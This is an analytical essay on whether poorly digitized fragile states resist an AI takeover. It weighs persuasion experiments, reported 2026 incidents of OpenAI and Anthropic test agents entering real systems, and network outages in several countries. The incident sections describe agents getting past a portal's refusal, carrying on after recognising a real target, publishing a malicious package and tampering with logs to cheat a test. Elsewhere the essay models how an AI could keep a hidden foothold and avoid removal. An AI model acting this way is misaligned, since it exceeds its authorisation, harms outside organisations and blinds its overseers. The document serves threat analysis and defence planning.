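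Speech removes much of that advantage. At a normal pace of about 150 words a minute, an AI would need two minutes to say 300 words that it could write almost instantly, and an impatient listener might interrupt or hang up. An AI on the phone might therefore persuade about as well as a very good human. It would still be formidable, because it could make thousands of calls at once without tiring. But I infer this from written conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may be more or less persuasive when they speak.

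Radio is further from anything the experiments tested. A broadcaster can't answer a listener's particular doubts, and listeners can discuss the message with their neighbours before acting on it. The experiments also paired strangers, while people in a village may rely on a religious leader or elder they have known all their lives. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already trusts. An AI might do better to persuade the leader or elder, if it could reach him.

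Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a much smaller decision than helping an intruder. A customs officer who lets an illegal shipment through risks his job and perhaps his life. A bribe would probably sway him more than a well-argued message, but these experiments didn't test bribes, and university ethics committees are unlikely to approve an experiment that measures how often officers accept them.

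## Incidents in 2026: who noticed AI agents on real systems, and how fast

AISI's ranges had no defenders, so they can't show whether anybody would notice an AI agent on a real network, but incidents from 2026 give some evidence. Agents from two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, got into outside organisations' systems without permission, and agents that AISI was testing acted on the open internet. The claim that low digitization leaves fragile states defenseless implies that a capable state would have noticed such agents. In most of these cases the victims didn't notice, even though they were far better equipped than a ministry in Juba.

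| Incident | Date of the action | Detected | By whom | Attributed to an AI | Affected party told | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July; to OpenAI on 20 July | Knew already; learned whose agents on 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | OpenAI | 11 August | 10 September | Nobody; portal closed 15 September |
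| Anthropic models and three organizations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July; one not reached by 30 July | In one case the model itself |
| AISI's internet-connected runs | 25–28 July | By 4 August | Unclear | By 4 August | Unclear | A human maintainer refused malicious code |

### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help them pass the test. They reached the open internet and were inside the company's systems from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

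Hugging Face caught the OpenAI models that had breached its systems. On 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement. It didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour in a test, but nobody there yet connected it with Hugging Face. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and found that they matched.

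Hugging Face could therefore tell on its own that an AI was behind the attack, but it needed OpenAI's records to learn which company to call. It was also unusually well placed to recognise an AI, because its staff work with AI models every day. The attack was conspicuous too. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. A tax office would have found it much harder to identify a quieter intruder.

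OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have. An alarm on 27 June led responders to one of the tests, but the staff on call advised them that they didn't need to stop it. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. One of the richest AI companies in the world had working alarms and staff on duty to answer them, and still misjudged what the alarms meant.

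Removal also took OpenAI nine days, even though it controlled the machines and employed the people who had built the models. It stopped the tests on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July it found one more version running and shut that down too. A government trying to remove an AI from equipment it doesn't own should expect to need longer.

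### The Medicare portal

Australia is a better test of the claim about states. It is rich and its government works. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, has security analysts on duty day and night. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the agency's Medicare statistics portal. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal had refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the refusal. It read non-public files, but neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it saw patients' records.

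Nothing published suggests that Services Australia noticed the breach. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in September, he said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that in October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed with a parliamentary committee's suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, and said the intrusion had not been very sophisticated. The government has since completed a review but, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), published only the recommendations, so the reason the agency missed the agent is still not public.

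OpenAI found the breach on 11 August while checking records of past training and testing, and waited 30 days before telling anyone outside the company. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He told the committee that a partial warning would have been better.

Emails and text messages that the government released in November show what happened to the warning. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out in order:

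- **10 September, 2.42 am:** OpenAI emails an inbox where members of the public can report security problems.
- **11 September, 2.12 pm:** Staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **14 September:** After a weekend, they begin to test whether the report is true.
- **15 September:** Specialists confirm the weakness. The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and takes the portal offline at 6 pm.
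- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

The agency therefore went from an unread email to a closed portal in less than six days, after almost twelve weeks of knowing nothing. It also spent some of the following days checking its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted. Closing the portal didn't stop the agent, though. OpenAI had found no sign that the agent had kept any access, so by September there was probably no access left to remove.

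### Anthropic's three cases, and a refusal

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and within a day had found six in which a model got into real systems, which belonged to three organizations. The earliest case dated from April. The models had been told in their instructions that they weren't connected to the internet, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

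Anthropic tried to inform all three organizations on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing. One of the three was a security company that routinely scans software for malicious code, so it is hard to blame a general lack of expertise.

One model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but another had reached the same conclusion in an earlier case and carried on. In the case involving the security company, a model put a harmful package on PyPI, a public software library. PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

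The AISI case also ended with a human maintainer, someone who looks after a piece of software, refusing malicious code during AISI's runs of 25–28 July. In a summary of that summer's disclosures, Sibenco dates AISI's report of the episode to 4 August.

Some defences work without anyone knowing that an AI is involved. A maintainer can see that a piece of code is harmful without knowing that an AI wrote it, and PyPI's filter didn't need that information either. Similarly, a payroll clerk can refuse to pay a soldier he has never seen, even in a country with no AI specialists. But checking has to be part of his job, and he has to be able to refuse without being fired.

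### Logs matter more than wealth

Most of the delay in these cases came before the developer knew what its own models had done.

| Incident | From the action to the developer's discovery | From discovery to warning the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 days | Same day |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic's earliest case | At least 85 days | 3 days |

The victims' wealth explains little of the delay. A rich government waited about as long as Anthropic's earliest victim, in both cases because nobody at the developer had yet read the right records. The delay can be much shorter when developers monitor their models live. Kwon told parliament that OpenAI now does this during tests, and that it was therefore able to warn the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas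 de IA* (2026). The speed of that warning did not depend on the quality of the state's own alarms, so a poor country could benefit from the same monitoring.

In October OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents, and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. Few governments could pay for such a search, and even those would need the company's data to run it.

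None of this helps against an AI on its own servers, such as those in the rented compound, and even a developer's records may be unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They found that some of the agents had tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to cheat on their test.

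Of the four victims whose experience is known, only Hugging Face noticed by itself, so the invented D of 0.8 for the well-defended country in the L, D, R model looks too high for an AI that no developer is watching. If D were 0.2 there, as in the poorly networked country, the chance that a foothold lasts would rise from 0.32 to about 0.76, far above the poorly networked country's 0.28. Low digitization would then look like the better protection, because the strong state would no longer be better at noticing intruders.

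That calculation probably goes too far. The Medicare agent came for some files and apparently left, whereas an AI that wants to maintain a foothold has to keep using it, and each use gives defenders another chance to notice it. But an AI attempting a takeover would have stronger reasons to hide than the agents in these incidents, which were after information or test answers. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things".

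Four incidents are also too few to calculate a rate from, and they are not a representative sample. Like the counts of human attacks, they leave out incidents that went unnoticed or unreported. They also leave out any intrusion that a victim blocked and attributed to an ordinary hacker. All the victims whose identity or business is public are in well-resourced settings.

An abandoned website comes a little closer to conditions in a fragile state. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the episode. The site had almost no users to complain, but outsiders could reconstruct what happened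 because the wiki kept a public history of every edit, which a ministry's payroll server does not have.

### The same breach in a country without a CERT

If the agent had got into a statistics site run by a health ministry in a country with no working CERT, events would have been the same until 10 September. OpenAI would have searched the same records and found the breach on the same day, since its search didn't depend on where the victim was.

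The two countries would differ in how they handled the email. Services Australia had an address for such reports and somebody who read it every day. The ministry might have only a general address on an old web page, with a password that only a former employee knows. A clerk who opened the message would see an unknown American sender claiming that a robot had broken into the ministry's server and offering a briefing. He could reasonably delete it as a fraud. One of Anthropic's three victims still could not be reached three days after the first attempt, though nobody has suggested that it was in a fragile state.

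Next, somebody would have to check OpenAI's claim about what the agent had done. Australia used specialists who test systems by trying to break into them, and then searched its logs. A ministry with neither such specialists nor logs would have to rely on the company's account, and nobody would correct anything the company had missed.

Closing the site could be the easiest step. If a foreign company hosted it, OpenAI could ask that company to take it offline, though the company might want the ministry's permission. If the site ran on a machine in the ministry's basement, somebody would have to find the machine and believe they had the authority to unplug it.

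The ministry might never hear from OpenAI. In September 2026, no American law required the company to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). The EU's AI Act does require reports of serious incidents from the most capable models, within 15 days, or two days for the gravest incidents. But those reports go to the EU's AI Office, and someone would have to pass them on to a ministry in Juba. Australia accepted 18 recommendations in November and plans legislation for 2027, though EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting rules. Albanese could complain to OpenAI's chief executive in person, and Kwon flew to Sydney to answer questions. A country with little commercial or diplomatic weight would find it harder to insist on its own rules.

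Failing to respond to this breach would have done the ministry little harm, because the agent had taken some files and gone. It would have done no harm in a country whose health ministry had no statistics site to break into. The failure would matter more if an agent stayed. In Australia, the warning would have started a search that might have removed the agent within days or weeks, whereas in the ministry it could have kept operating while an email describing exactly how it had got in went unread.

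Fixing this would be much cheaper than matching Australia's security centre. The ministry needs an address that developers can find, someone to read the messages, and a standing order that lets that person disconnect a system. A neighbouring country's CERT could receive the warnings and judge whether they are genuine, but the ministry would still need to pay someone to answer the CERT's calls.

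## Case histories: what happened when networks failed in weakly defended countries

An unread warning does little harm if the intruder has only copied files, but when systems stop working, people can't collect their wages or call an ambulance, whether or not anyone in government understands the cause. This has happened in several weakly defended countries, and people's responses show how much paper, cash and backup connections protected them.

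| Case | Cause | What stopped | What people used instead | Recovery | Who helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanuatu, November 2022 | Criminals, probably with ransomware | Government email, phones and records | Notepads, personal email | 70% of servers in under four weeks, the rest over months | Australia |
| Costa Rica, April–June 2022 | Two criminal groups, Conti and Hive | Tax and customs, then health records | Paper forms | Almost two months for tax and customs | United States, Israel, Spain |
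| Somalia, June–July 2017 | A cut undersea cable | Internet in the south and centre | Improvisation by each business | Just over three weeks | A repair ship from Oman |
| Sudan, from February 2024 | A paramilitary force, by most accounts | Phones and internet in most of the country | Satellite terminals, communal kitchens | Weeks in some areas, longer in others | Phone companies' own engineers |
| Afghanistan, autumn 2025 | The Taliban leader's order | Phones and internet nationwide | Cash in hand, radios, messengers | 48 hours | Reportedly, ministers in Kabul |

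No AI was involved in these cases, and nobody tried to gain lasting control of a country by hiding in a network. The paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) wanted to rule Sudan, but they tried to take it with soldiers. The cases are therefore poor evidence about whether an AI could keep a foothold.

### What paper could replace

Vanuatu is a Pacific island country of about 330,000 people. On 6 November 2022, the first official day of a new government, a cyberattack began that locked officials out of every state-run computer system. The attackers probably used ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment for the key. SecurityWeek reports that the attack knocked out emergency services, email and phone lines for weeks.

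Some tasks that needed little more than a form and someone to carry it continued by hand. Port workers registered cargo with pen and paper, according to the journalist Yan Zhuang, and the tax office accepted payments in person and typed them into a spreadsheet. Cyber Daily's *Vanuatu still recovering from crippling cyber attacks, but Australia is helping* (2022) describes hospitals in the capital requesting medicines on paper.

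Other work stopped because it needed old records. Islands Business' *Vanuatu ransomware attack a lesson for others* reports that hospitals cancelled operations because doctors couldn't read their patients' histories, and that criminal cases stalled while the courts tried to recover their files. A clerk can record new information on paper but can't recover a medical history that exists only on an encrypted server. The attackers had apparently encrypted the government's backups too. Glen Craig, who chairs the Vanuatu Business Resilience Council, said most of the data recovered came from people's own backup drives. Vanuatu needed the non-digital copies of important records that Dubber and Lazar recommend.

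Much of the fallback was digital. The attack hadn't affected the private sector, so officials opened Gmail accounts and, in Craig's words, "the entire sovereign nation of Vanuatu was running on personal email". This got ministries working again, but it would be risky against an AI, because a citizen who receives an instruction from a new Gmail account can't easily tell whether it came from a tax inspector, a criminal or an AI.

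Most people wouldn't consider Costa Rica, a stable middle-income democracy, fragile, but its case shows what happens when a country relies less on paper. In April 2022, the criminal group Conti attacked the finance ministry's systems and other services and demanded $20 million. According to Reed (2022), the Treasury told civil servants that it couldn't pay them on time and that they would have to claim their salaries by email or on paper.

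On 31 May a second attack, with the Hive ransomware, hit the Costa Rican Social Security Fund, which runs the health system. Local reports cited by Q Costa Rica put the damage at 759 of its 1,500 servers and 10,400 computers. The health service began printing discontinued paper forms, which it could do because it still had them and, presumably, plenty of staff who remembered them. Even so, small rural health centres, which had the fewest computers, were among the first to shut. Esteban Jimenez, who founded a Costa Rican cyber security consultancy, told Krebs on Security that many had to close because they lacked equipment or couldn't communicate with their area offices.

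When the Taliban leader cut phones and internet for 48 hours in 2025, Afghan hospitals could still register patients by hand, but they had no fast enough way to call for help. *Out of reach* (2025), a briefing paper by the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), draws on interviews with 111 people. One man with chest pains waited for hours because staff had to register every patient by hand. A district hospital in Laghman province ran out of antibiotics and intravenous fluids and couldn't phone the provincial office for more. Then its ambulance broke down. A pregnant woman arrived with severe bleeding, staff had to wait hours while somebody took a message to the provincial centre, and her baby died.

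Paper therefore works best for recording new information. It is much worse at replacing old records or a phone call, and a poor country may need the phone call more. The Laghman hospital has few specialists and small stocks, so it depends on asking others for what it lacks. Counting its computers would give little idea of how badly it would do without a network.

Cash had similar limits. Afghans could still spend the banknotes they had, but they couldn't get more, because almost every bank closed and the cash machines failed. Informal money changers, who serve people without bank accounts, had to close too, since they use online systems to check exchange rates and settle with one another. Shopkeepers who normally sold on credit refused to, according to UNAMA. Aid workers at the border registered people by hand after their biometric system failed, then ran out of cash to give them.

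### Outside help, and making sure the attackers had gone

Australia sent a team of specialists to Vanuatu. RNZ's *Most government servers back on after cyber attack says Vanuatu PM* (2022) reported that 70% of government servers were running again by 1 December, 25 days after the attack began. In mid-December the foreign minister put the recovery at about 75%, and rebuilding and securing the servers took several months. NSCS's *Cyber Security in Vanuatu*, a government booklet, says only that the systems were down for "over 11 days". That figure may cover only the period when everything was off.

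Part of the delay was deliberate. Carsten Rudolph, a cyber security professor at Monash University, told Tech Monitor (republished by Islands Business) that the careful approach prevented further break-ins during the work and seemed to leave the attackers no hidden way back in. Costa Rica, by contrast, suffered different attacks over months. *Costa Rica Ransomware Attack*, by the security consultancy ASERO, says the country's tax and customs systems restarted after almost two months.

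Vanuatu's recovery is encouraging about removal (R in the L, D, R model), because a country with a small, new CERT got rid of an intruder with a neighbour's help. But the intruder had announced itself and probably wasn't trying to stay. An AI trying to stay might have copied itself onto the personal drives from which officials restored their data, and checking every drive would have taken much longer.

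Some of the help Costa Rica received works only against people. The United States assisted with recovery and also offered $10 million for information identifying Conti's leaders, according to CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*. Police forces from several countries effectively shut down the Hive group in January 2023. An AI has no leader for an informant to identify, although a reward could help police find its human brokers.

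Help also depends on whether anyone is free to give it. Australia had one small neighbour to help in November 2022, and might have had nobody to spare if its own hospitals had been under attack. A shared regional team could address this, but an attempt to create a Pacific CERT failed. Rudolph says it failed because small states would have had to give up control over their own systems. Having a neighbouring country's CERT take calls for a weak ministry would raise the same objection.

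Sudan's phone companies repaired their networks without foreign teams by building new data centres in army-held Port Sudan. This worked because the RSF could not reach part of the country; a government without a safe city would have had nowhere to rebuild.

### Countries that depend on one or two networks

Somalia had no effective national government for most of the two decades after 1991, yet Somalis adopted mobile money faster than most of the world. The World Bank estimated in 2018 that over 70% of adults used it regularly. Several phone companies offer it, but Hormuud dominates in the south and centre, Golis in Puntland and Telesom in Somaliland. Many Somali banknotes are worn out or counterfeit, so people can't easily go back to cash. A fault at Hormuud could stop most people in Mogadishu from buying food.

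Somalia's internet outage of 2017 is only a partial test of this. On 24 June a break in EASSy, an undersea cable along the East African coast, cut off internet access in southern and central Somalia, including Mogadishu. Officials and internet providers blamed a commercial ship. Africanews' *Somalia hit by internet outage after fibre optic cables are cut* (2017) reports that the outage affected money transfers at the end of Ramadan, when many families abroad send money home. One internet provider's clients could no longer print passports or plane tickets, according to The Express Tribune's *Internet outage in violence-plagued Somalia is extra headache for businesses*. But Somali mobile money works mainly through short codes sent over the phone network, without the internet. This may be why the reports describe trouble with remittances but contain little about people being unable to pay in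 shops.

Somalia's telecoms minister put the loss at about $10 million a day. *Somalia's internet outage costing country $10 million a day* (2017) gives his running total as more than $130 million after two weeks, and at that rate the whole outage would have cost about $230 million. His estimate is probably too high, because Somalia's entire economy produced perhaps $20 million a day, and it is hard to believe that half of it stopped in a country with so many herders and farmers. But he was right that the damage was large for a country where few people were online.

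Somalia had to wait for engineers to sail from Oman to repair the cable, and Hormuud announced on 17 July that service was back, according to Guled (2017) in *Somalia's internet returns after 3-week outage caused outcry*. The same cable failed again in May 2024, together with another called SEACOM, this time reducing connectivity across several East African countries. Repairs again took about three weeks, according to the Internet Society's *2024 East Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* (2024).

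Sudan's dependence was harder to see, because people there had several payment apps. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, lists the Bank of Khartoum's Bankak, Fawry, MoMo, Cashi and SyberPay, and says even informal traders widely accepted such apps. Bankak had kept working through the first ten months of the war, when fighting damaged many banks and looters took people's cash and other belongings. But all the apps needed a connection, and the country's three big providers, Zain, Sudani and MTN, had their main data centres in parts of Khartoum that the RSF controlled.

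The RSF began shutting down Sudan's networks on 5 February 2024 and completed the blackout two days later, according to industry sources in Reuters' *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (2024). Sources also said RSF soldiers had threatened to do this unless engineers restored service in Darfur, the western region the RSF held. An RSF source denied responsibility. A telecoms official in AAP's *Sudan left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* blamed Darfur's own long outage on a lack of fuel and dangerous working conditions. If the industry sources are right, soldiers in a few buildings cut off most of a country of almost 50 million people.

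People who had stopped using cash now had to buy it. Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan* reports that traders in parts of Khartoum state charged a 30% commission to turn a bank transfer into banknotes. The Africanists' *Communication blackout* describes a woman in Khartoum who had supported a large family with money that relatives abroad sent through an app. After the blackout stopped these transfers, the family depended on a communal kitchen run by volunteers. The kitchens also needed the network, and Dabanga's *Emergency room* reports that the blackout closed three central kitchens and ended plans for five more, just as more people needed them.

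Sudani's network returned after the company opened a new data centre in Port Sudan, and a second provider later did the same. In March, Amnesty International's *Sudan* (2024) still described a near-total blackout. Meanwhile, Starlink satellite terminals had spread despite a government order against them. In one district of Omdurman, next to Khartoum, the army provided some satellite access, and people crowded round with their phones to use it. A resident quoted in Voice of Nigeria's *Sudanese seek connections through Starlink after weeks of blackouts* said people were learning of a father's or brother's death one or two weeks late.

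Somalia and Sudan are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that low digitization protects fragile states. An AI could gain influence over millions of people there through one payment company or a few data centres, without having to find scattered computers. The invented value of 0.3 for L, the chance of finding a usable lever, looks too low for either country. But having few important systems also makes them easier to guard. In Mogadishu, Hormuud employees would probably do this, so the skill of one company's security staff could matter more than anything the government does.

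Controlling such a network also doesn't give control of the country. The RSF could make people hungry by cutting them off, but this didn't make them obey, and the army kept fighting. An AI that controlled a payment system could instead reward people who cooperated and freeze the accounts of those who refused. None of the five cases tests this, because it requires a working network, and everyone who interfered with a network stopped it from working.

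### Outages without an explanation

These failures were all obvious without sophisticated monitoring. In Costa Rica printers spewed out garbage, and in the other countries screens or phones went dead. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether a weak state would notice a quiet intruder like the one in Australia's Medicare portal. They are more useful for studying attribution, which often went badly.

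In January 2017, five months before Somalia's long outage, Mogadishu lost its internet connection during a presidential debate. CircleID's *Telecom heroics in Somalia* (2017) explains that engineers had taken the EASSy undersea cable out of service to repair a break near Madagascar. Twelve candidates walked out, believing the outage was a political trick. Their suspicion was reasonable, since political tricks were common in Somalia and nobody had announced the repair.

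Afghans had even less information during the shutdown of 2025, and rumours spread that American troops had landed at Bagram air base or that there had been a coup. A journalist told UNAMA that some members of the Taliban authorities tried to flee. *The Taliban government in Afghanistan rejects reports of a nationwide internet ban*, an Associated Press report published by Castanet, quotes a statement in the chief spokesman's name blaming worn-out fibre-optic cables. According to UNAMA, he later denied the report, and the government never gave an official reason.

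Although Vanuatu had a CERT and help from Australian specialists, nobody has published a detailed account of how the attackers got in. If an AI caused an outage in such a country, most people would probably blame an existing enemy. A government that cut its own network to stop an AI would also suffer, because people who had heard no explanation might mistake the shutdown for a coup.

Afghan radio stations that broadcast without the internet stayed on the air, although their reporters couldn't phone anyone and one station filled the time with old programmes. A government that had prepared a message could have used these stations to explain what was happening.

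### Switching off a whole country

Afghanistan shows that a poor and isolated government can cut its networks on purpose. The Taliban's supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, began with individual provinces. On 15 September 2025 the authorities in Balkh suspended fibre-optic internet to "prevent vice", and other provinces followed over the next two days. According to Internet Society's *Fibre disconnected in Afghanistan*, the government had failed to reach an agreement with the phone companies. At 5 pm on 29 September the government shut down the fibre network nationwide, which also cut mobile phone service. The National's *Mobile and internet networks return to Afghanistan after nationwide shutdown* (2025) reports that an official had told AFP that 8,000 to 9,000 telecoms towers would be shut down "until further notice".

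The Taliban could disconnect the country because they controlled all of its territory and because phones and internet shared one fibre network. Sudan's government had neither advantage in 2024, when its enemy held the data centres. Whether a weak state can disconnect therefore depends on who holds a few buildings and whether the staff inside follow orders.

The shutdown in Afghanistan, one of the poorest countries in the world, did harm from the first night, although in theory shutdowns were supposed to do less harm in poor countries, where people pay in cash and draw water by hand. A doctor in Badghis province told UNAMA that five malnourished children died that night because the hospital was short of staff and couldn't call doctors in. A health worker in Zabul said three children died because the hospital couldn't reach relatives to fetch blood from the blood bank. An aid organisation reported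 that at least two elderly people died after the outage delayed them at a border crossing.

Including the baby in Laghman, these accounts describe at least eleven deaths, but they are not a national count. UNAMA heard them from people who worked there and doesn't say that it checked medical records. Some of the children might have died anyway, since severe malnutrition kills many children in Afghan hospitals in ordinary weeks. The 111 interviewees probably didn't know about every death. A shutdown in Tallinn would cost far more money, but its hospitals would have more doctors on site and larger stocks of blood.

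The shutdown lasted only two days. Asia-Plus' *Split within the Taliban* (2026) recounts the BBC's finding that senior ministers in Kabul warned the prime minister that a long blackout would cripple the banks and essential state services, then had the internet switched back on against Akhundzada's order. The Taliban's spokesman called the BBC's report "unfounded", according to Dawn's *Taliban leader's speech lays bare 'Kandahar vs Kabul' divide* (2026). If the BBC is right, even a leader who tolerates very little dissent couldn't keep his country offline for three days. Technicians searching for an AI might need weeks or months. The ministers might have waited longer if they had believed the network was dangerous, but an AI would have a strong reason to persuade at least one of them that it was safe.

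A planned shutdown could do less damage than this one, which came without public warning at the end of the month, when salaries were due. With a week's notice, hospitals could have stocked up on blood and medicine, and banks could have paid out more cash. The authorities could also leave some users connected. After the cuts of mid-September, some provinces reconnected government offices, banks and UN offices while ordinary users stayed offline. Keeping such users connected would protect the payroll, but an AI that had got into the payroll system would stay connected too.

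A shutdown also wouldn't disconnect anyone with another way to connect. AFP's *Error 404* (2025) describes Afghans travelling to border towns to pick up signals from Iran and Pakistan, and UN News' *Taliban internet blackout leaves Afghans in limbo while needs surge* (2025) reports that the UN's top official in Kabul spoke to reporters over a patchy satellite link. The rented compound in the capital also has a satellite dish, so the AI inside could keep working until the satellite company cut it off, even though its neighbours would lose phone service. The police looking for it would find it harder than usual to communicate, as Afghan police did when they had to use high-frequency radio and send messengers on motorcycles.

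A police officer in Somalia credited the 2017 internet outage with a drop in attacks by militants, The Express Tribune reports. This is one officer's impression of about three weeks, and such attacks rise and fall for many reasons. It is plausible that people who organise violence online find it harder without a connection, and that an AI directing a militia from abroad would have the same difficulty if the militia had no satellite terminal.

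Banning smartphones for officials would be less drastic. In June 2026 Akhundzada reportedly banned them for government employees and members of the Taliban, and warned that offenders could face a military court. *В Афганистане госслужащим запретили пользоваться смартфонами* (Афанасьев, 2026) attributes the report to the broadcaster Afghanistan International, which said the order was oral. Whatever its purpose, such a ban would make it harder for an AI to reach the people whose help would be most useful to it, while leaving hospitals and banks online. But an official with an old-fashioned phone could still take a call from a broker.

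## Ukraine: a country at war whose cyber defence improved

Russia has attacked Ukraine's computer networks since 2014, and in February 2022 it began a full-scale invasion. The Ukrainian government reports that serious cyber incidents fell from 59 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, which suggests that war damage alone does not make a country's networks easier to attack. Ukraine ranks 22nd on the Fragile States Index, so its record is relevant to whether other fragile states could also improve their cyber defence. But the evidence is limited because most of the figures come from the government itself, and the attackers were people rather than AI systems.

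### Six attacks in ten years

| Attack | Damage | What people did instead | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without electricity | Crews closed circuit breakers by hand | Up to six hours for power, months for control systems |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Perhaps a tenth of the country's computers | Cash, paper, hand-held instruments | Days to weeks; some data lost for good |
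| Viasat, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe | Landlines, mobile phones, later Starlink | Days for the network, weeks or more for modems |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | 24 million mobile subscribers cut off | Other companies' SIM cards, Wi-Fi | Eight days |
| State registers, December 2024 | Property, court and civil records offline | Paper forms for some services | A few weeks |
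| Railway, March 2025 | Online tickets and other IT systems | Paper tickets | 89 hours for basic services, 46 days in full |

On 23 December 2015, workers at a power company in western Ukraine watched a mouse pointer move across a screen by itself and open one circuit breaker after another. Hackers had got into three regional companies months earlier by emailing infected documents to staff. They also flooded a call centre so that customers couldn't report the outage, and damaged the devices that let operators close the breakers remotely. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. Repairing the control systems took months, during which staff ran parts of the grid manually.

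This worked because the grid was old enough to have breakers that people could operate on site, and the companies still employed people who knew how. A collapsed state may have similar breakers but lack crews who can operate them.

In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims couldn't recover their data even if they paid. It hit ministries, banks, hospitals and Kyiv's main airport, and workers at Chernobyl had to measure radiation with hand-held instruments. One official estimated that it had wiped a tenth of all the computers in Ukraine. The American government later put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

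One of the foreign victims was Maersk, a Danish shipping company with an office in Ukraine. NotPetya destroyed nearly every copy of the data that Maersk needed to rebuild its network. The only surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had by chance disconnected a server before NotPetya could reach it. Even with this copy, Maersk needed hundreds of engineers and about ten days to rebuild the network.

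About an hour before the invasion on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled modems on a satellite network run by Viasat, an American company whose customers included Ukraine's armed forces. The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. Viasat stabilised the network within days but had to send out about 30,000 replacement modems. A Ukrainian official first described a huge loss of communications, then explained that the army had used the satellite link mainly as a backup.

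The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, affected far more people, cutting off about 24 million subscribers on 12 December 2023. Air-raid sirens failed in some places, some bank machines stopped working, and the city of Lviv had to switch off its street lights by hand. Kyivstar restored its services by 20 December. Ukraine's Security Service later said that the hackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May.

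A year later, hackers tried to destroy the data in the justice ministry's registers. For a few weeks, Ukrainians could not sell cars, file legal claims or register marriages digitally, according to the interviewer in *Head of SSSCIP*, published by Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA). The interview is with Oleksandr Potii, who runs the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP), the Ukrainian government's main cyber security agency. He concludes from the attack that organisations should keep backups isolated from the systems they use every day.

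The railway did better at keeping its main service going. When its IT systems failed on 23 March 2025, passengers queued for paper tickets, but the trains kept running. Basic online services returned in standby mode after about 89 hours, according to *Огляд національної системи кібербезпеки України 2025*, a review of the country's cyber security by the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. Specialists checked the backups for backdoors before the railway relied on them. It announced a full recovery on 8 May.

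Recovery times did not get shorter over the decade, though they are hard to compare because closing a circuit breaker is much easier than rebuilding a mobile network. The better evidence of improvement is attacks that did little or no harm. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders and foreign specialists found malicious software that hackers had planted at an energy company and set to cut power to as many as two million people, and they stopped most or all of the attack. The hackers were from Sandworm, the Russian military unit that had carried out the 2015 attack. Sandworm did cause a power cut in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes, so the improved defences were still not reliable.

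### More incidents, but fewer serious ones

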